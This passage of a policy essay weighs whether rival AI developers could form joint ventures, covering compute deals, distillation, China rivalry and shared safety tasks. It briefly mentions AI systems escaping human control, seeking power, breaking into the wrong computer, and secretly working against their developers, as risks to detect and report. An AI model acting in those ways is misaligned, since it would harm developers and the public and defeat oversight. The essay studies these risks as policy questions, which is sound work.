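OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. Its count is narrower than the one in Anthropic's filing. Microsoft is third at $71 billion, but it also builds its own data centres.

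Competitors rent computing to each other. Anthropic's commitments included $121.3 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceX, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026). Both companies make competing models. Anthropic can use their machines without showing them how it trains its models, so it has less need for a joint venture.

The cost condition could come to hold for the leading developers. Anthropic's commitments were about six times its available cash, investments and credit, so it is relying on continued growth. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the high price of short-term computing helped push it into an operating loss. A developer in serious trouble might look for partners, but it might instead sell itself to a larger company. The cost condition already holds for smaller developers such as Mistral, so an "Airbus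 for AI" makes more sense for them than for the leaders.

Governments would find it hard to buy influence over AI companies. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $190 million a day in the third quarter. The Pentagon gave SEMATECH up to $100 million a year, which would cover less than two days of those expenses even after adjusting for inflation. Governments can still bring the companies together, but they would have to rely more on laws, contracts and export licences than on subsidies.

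### Models are too close to products

SEMATECH's members could share tools because they sold chips, and drug companies could share genetic maps because they sold medicines. AI developers, however, sell access to their models. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. When new models affect sales this quickly, a company can hardly treat the research behind them as precompetitive.

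An opinion piece in The Fulcrum proposes a "SEMATECH for AI" that would fund precompetitive research for a limited time and share the results widely. The idea is sensible if members choose carefully what to research together. SEMATECH succeeded only after it gave up sharing manufacturing processes, and AI's closest equivalent to those is methods for training models. Software for testing models or protecting data centres would be more like a shared tool.

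Sharing is even harder when one partner is ahead. Suppose one developer knows ten useful training techniques and another knows six, four of which they have in common. If they share everything, the leader learns two techniques and the follower learns six. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown, so it would probably have given away more than it received. But OpenAI had been the clear leader in early 2023. Companies that can't be sure of staying ahead have some reason to agree on rules that would protect them if they fell behind.

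Developers also differ widely in their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A careful developer would take a risk by sharing its most capable methods with a partner that had a failing grade, even if the two were not competing.

### Secrets leak, but not evenly

A developer can keep its model weights on its own computers and sell only remote access. This resembles GE's sealed engine core but gives weaker protection. Snecma could not learn to make the core by running the engine, whereas a customer can ask an AI model millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

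Distillation lets a competitor catch up more cheaply, even though it does not reveal the original model's weights or training methods. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, leaks like this are a reason to cooperate. But American companies could hardly form a joint venture with the Chinese companies they accuse of copying them, and the US government would probably not allow it.

Researchers also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several competitors, offering some of them pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. California, where most leading developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave cannot legally take model weights or internal documents, but they will remember which experiments worked.

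These leaks probably weaken the case for a joint venture among the American developers. A company that can hire a rival's researcher gets much of what a partnership would offer without opening its own laboratory to that rival. A company that expects a partner's engineers to leave for a third competitor also has more reason to keep them away from its best work.

### Consortia form too slowly

GE and Snecma took four years to go from a meeting in a hotel bar to a joint company. CERN took almost five years from the first official proposal to a treaty in force, and ITER took 21 years from the Geneva summit to its agreement. Half of the Japanese consortia lasted between four and eight years once they had started.

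AI developers work much faster. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic rushed to secure computing after unexpected demand for its products. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, it would be just over 1% of its original level after four years of negotiations. By then, many outsiders could train on their own the models that the partners had planned a data centre for.

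Rivals can cooperate quickly if the task is narrow. Japan's chipmakers started their joint laboratory about a year after the rumours about IBM, and the genome laboratories agreed on rapid data release at a single meeting. In 2020 American antitrust officials promised to answer drug companies within seven days. None of these groups had to build an organisation from nothing while its members' products changed every few months.

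A slowdown in AI development would give companies more time to negotiate. But they would first have to agree to slow down, and the antitrust dispute shows how difficult that is. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that real safety work may not break the law, but that fear of breaking it could still deter companies from doing that work.

### Does rivalry with China unite American companies?

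Fear of Japan helped unite American chipmakers in 1987, and fear of China could do the same for AI developers. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which could in principle bring the companies into a single project.

So far, American leaders have mostly used China as a reason to keep developing AI. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Rendall and colleagues quote both as examples of the belief that a race is already under way, and warn that this belief makes cooperation with China on safety research much harder.

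They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the idea largely to American companies and commentators. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its more powerful chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Still, China's plans are partly secret, and a government that believed it was behind would have good reason not to announce that it was trying to catch up.

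The comparison with 1987 is weak because American chipmakers were losing sales then, and no single company could save its suppliers. The leading American AI developers are growing fast, and each can still hope to win by itself. China probably worries them enough to make them resist a pause, but not enough to make them share their best methods.

Rivalry has not stopped all contact between the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more often than those of any other two countries. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That narrow promise ruled out something neither wanted to happen and did not require them to share any technology.

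### Is losing control of AI a common threat?

An AI system that escaped human control could harm its developer, the developer's competitors and their countries. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state would benefit if a rival lost control. In the 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side could have started a war.

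Companies increasingly talk as though they share such a threat, and Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI systems would seek power by 2043.

The companies' actions are less encouraging than their statements. Two months before Musk supported the slowdown, his AI business received a failing grade for safety. Anthropic called for a slower pace during a huge expansion. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because Anthropic needs computing to serve customers as well as to train models, and a company that slowed down by itself might lose its influence. But the companies' spending alone gives no sign that they are worried about going too fast.

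The threat is also hard to see. American chipmakers could watch their market share fall from year to year, while a developer may have no comparable warning before it loses control of a system. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence will tend to dismiss the danger as science fiction. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could lead policymakers to take it seriously.

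Fear of China can also outweigh fear of losing control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was worse. For now, the shared fear seems strong enough to get companies to exchange warnings and discuss standards, but it has not led any of them to give up a lead.

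### Five narrower tasks

Rivals who will not build a model together may still share parts of the work. The same conditions suggest which parts.

| Task | Distance from products | Risk to secrets | Can others check the work? | Prospects among leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities | Far | Low for most reports | Partly, because companies can stay silent | Good, and already under way |
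| Evaluation methods | Fairly far | Low to high, depending on the test | Yes, by repeating the tests | Good for ordinary tests |
| Alignment research | Varies | Varies | Partly | Good if it doesn't improve products |
| Tools to verify agreements | Far | Low in research, higher in inspections | Yes | Good, but the tools are immature |
| Joint training of a frontier model | None | High | Partly | Poor |

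Bucknall and colleagues assessed similar tasks for rival states. They asked whether cooperation would speed up AI development in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They judged verification tools and common protocols easier to share than computing infrastructure and evaluations. Companies have different secrets from states, but much of the reasoning applies to them too.

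**Incidents and vulnerabilities.** A developer can report that its AI agent broke into the wrong computer without explaining how it trained the agent. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never became public. To fill the gap, developers would have to agree on what counts as an incident, who should hear about it and how soon. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum recommends learning from aviation and nuclear energy, and describes AI's reporting systems as at an early stage.

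Embarrassment is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than trade secrets. SEMATECH's members submitted their factory figures anonymously, and AI companies could report incidents through a similar intermediary. But with only five or so leading developers, competitors could often guess who had reported an unusual incident. Companies may need a legal duty to report, or protection from having their reports used against them.

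**Evaluation methods.** Developers can share a test for false or biased answers at little risk. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use may also improve the model. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many problems, and developers later built this approach into their products. Someone trying to develop a dangerous skill can also use a good test of it to measure their progress.

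An independent tester can reduce the problem. According to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*, the evaluation group METR began a pilot in February 2026 to assess the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company can show such a group information it would never show the other three, provided it trusts the group to keep each company's information separate.

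**Tools to verify agreements.** If developers or states agreed to limit their training runs, each would need to check that the others complied. A verification tool might confirm how much computing power a run used without revealing anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

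Such tools would not make anyone's products better, so companies have little to lose by developing them together. Using them is riskier, because an inspector in a data centre might also learn how its security works, and a partner could build a hidden way to cheat into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. The technology still needs a lot of work, and no company will earn much by doing it, so it is a good use of public or pooled money.

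For the leading developers, training a frontier model together would meet almost none of the conditions that made sharing possible. The model would compete with their own products, they would have to reveal their best methods, and negotiating the partnership might take longer than the model would stay competitive. A safer compromise for states would be a shared computing centre for safety research, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, though someone could misuse its machines to build more dangerous models.

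### Why some safety research is hard to share

Alignment research is the hardest of these tasks to classify, because much of it also makes models more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but also better at following instructions.

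The commercial benefit can be large. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its ordinary GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times as large. A company that shares such a technique makes other developers' models safer and also improves its competitors' products. Sharing may also speed up the race, because developers can release models sooner if the technique makes them reliable.

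Other safety research has almost no commercial value. A method for detecting whether a model is secretly working against its developer may never win a customer, so a company that discovers one loses little by publishing it. But for the same reason, companies have little incentive to pay for this work, and they will tend to fund safety research they don't want to share instead.

Pooled money would therefore do the most good on research with the least commercial value. The members could pay universities or an independent laboratory to do the work, as the SNP Consortium did, so they wouldn't have to lend their best researchers or reveal their methods. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. Developers and states could also publish their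 findings, which requires no agreement.

Companies will not always know in advance which kind of research they are doing. A tool for understanding a model's internal reasoning might be built to catch deception and turn out to help fix ordinary mistakes. Members would then be tempted to continue the work privately, as Japanese companies did when consortium research began to look profitable. An agreement could require them to publish anything they discover with joint funds, but it could hardly stop them from running the next experiment in their own labs.
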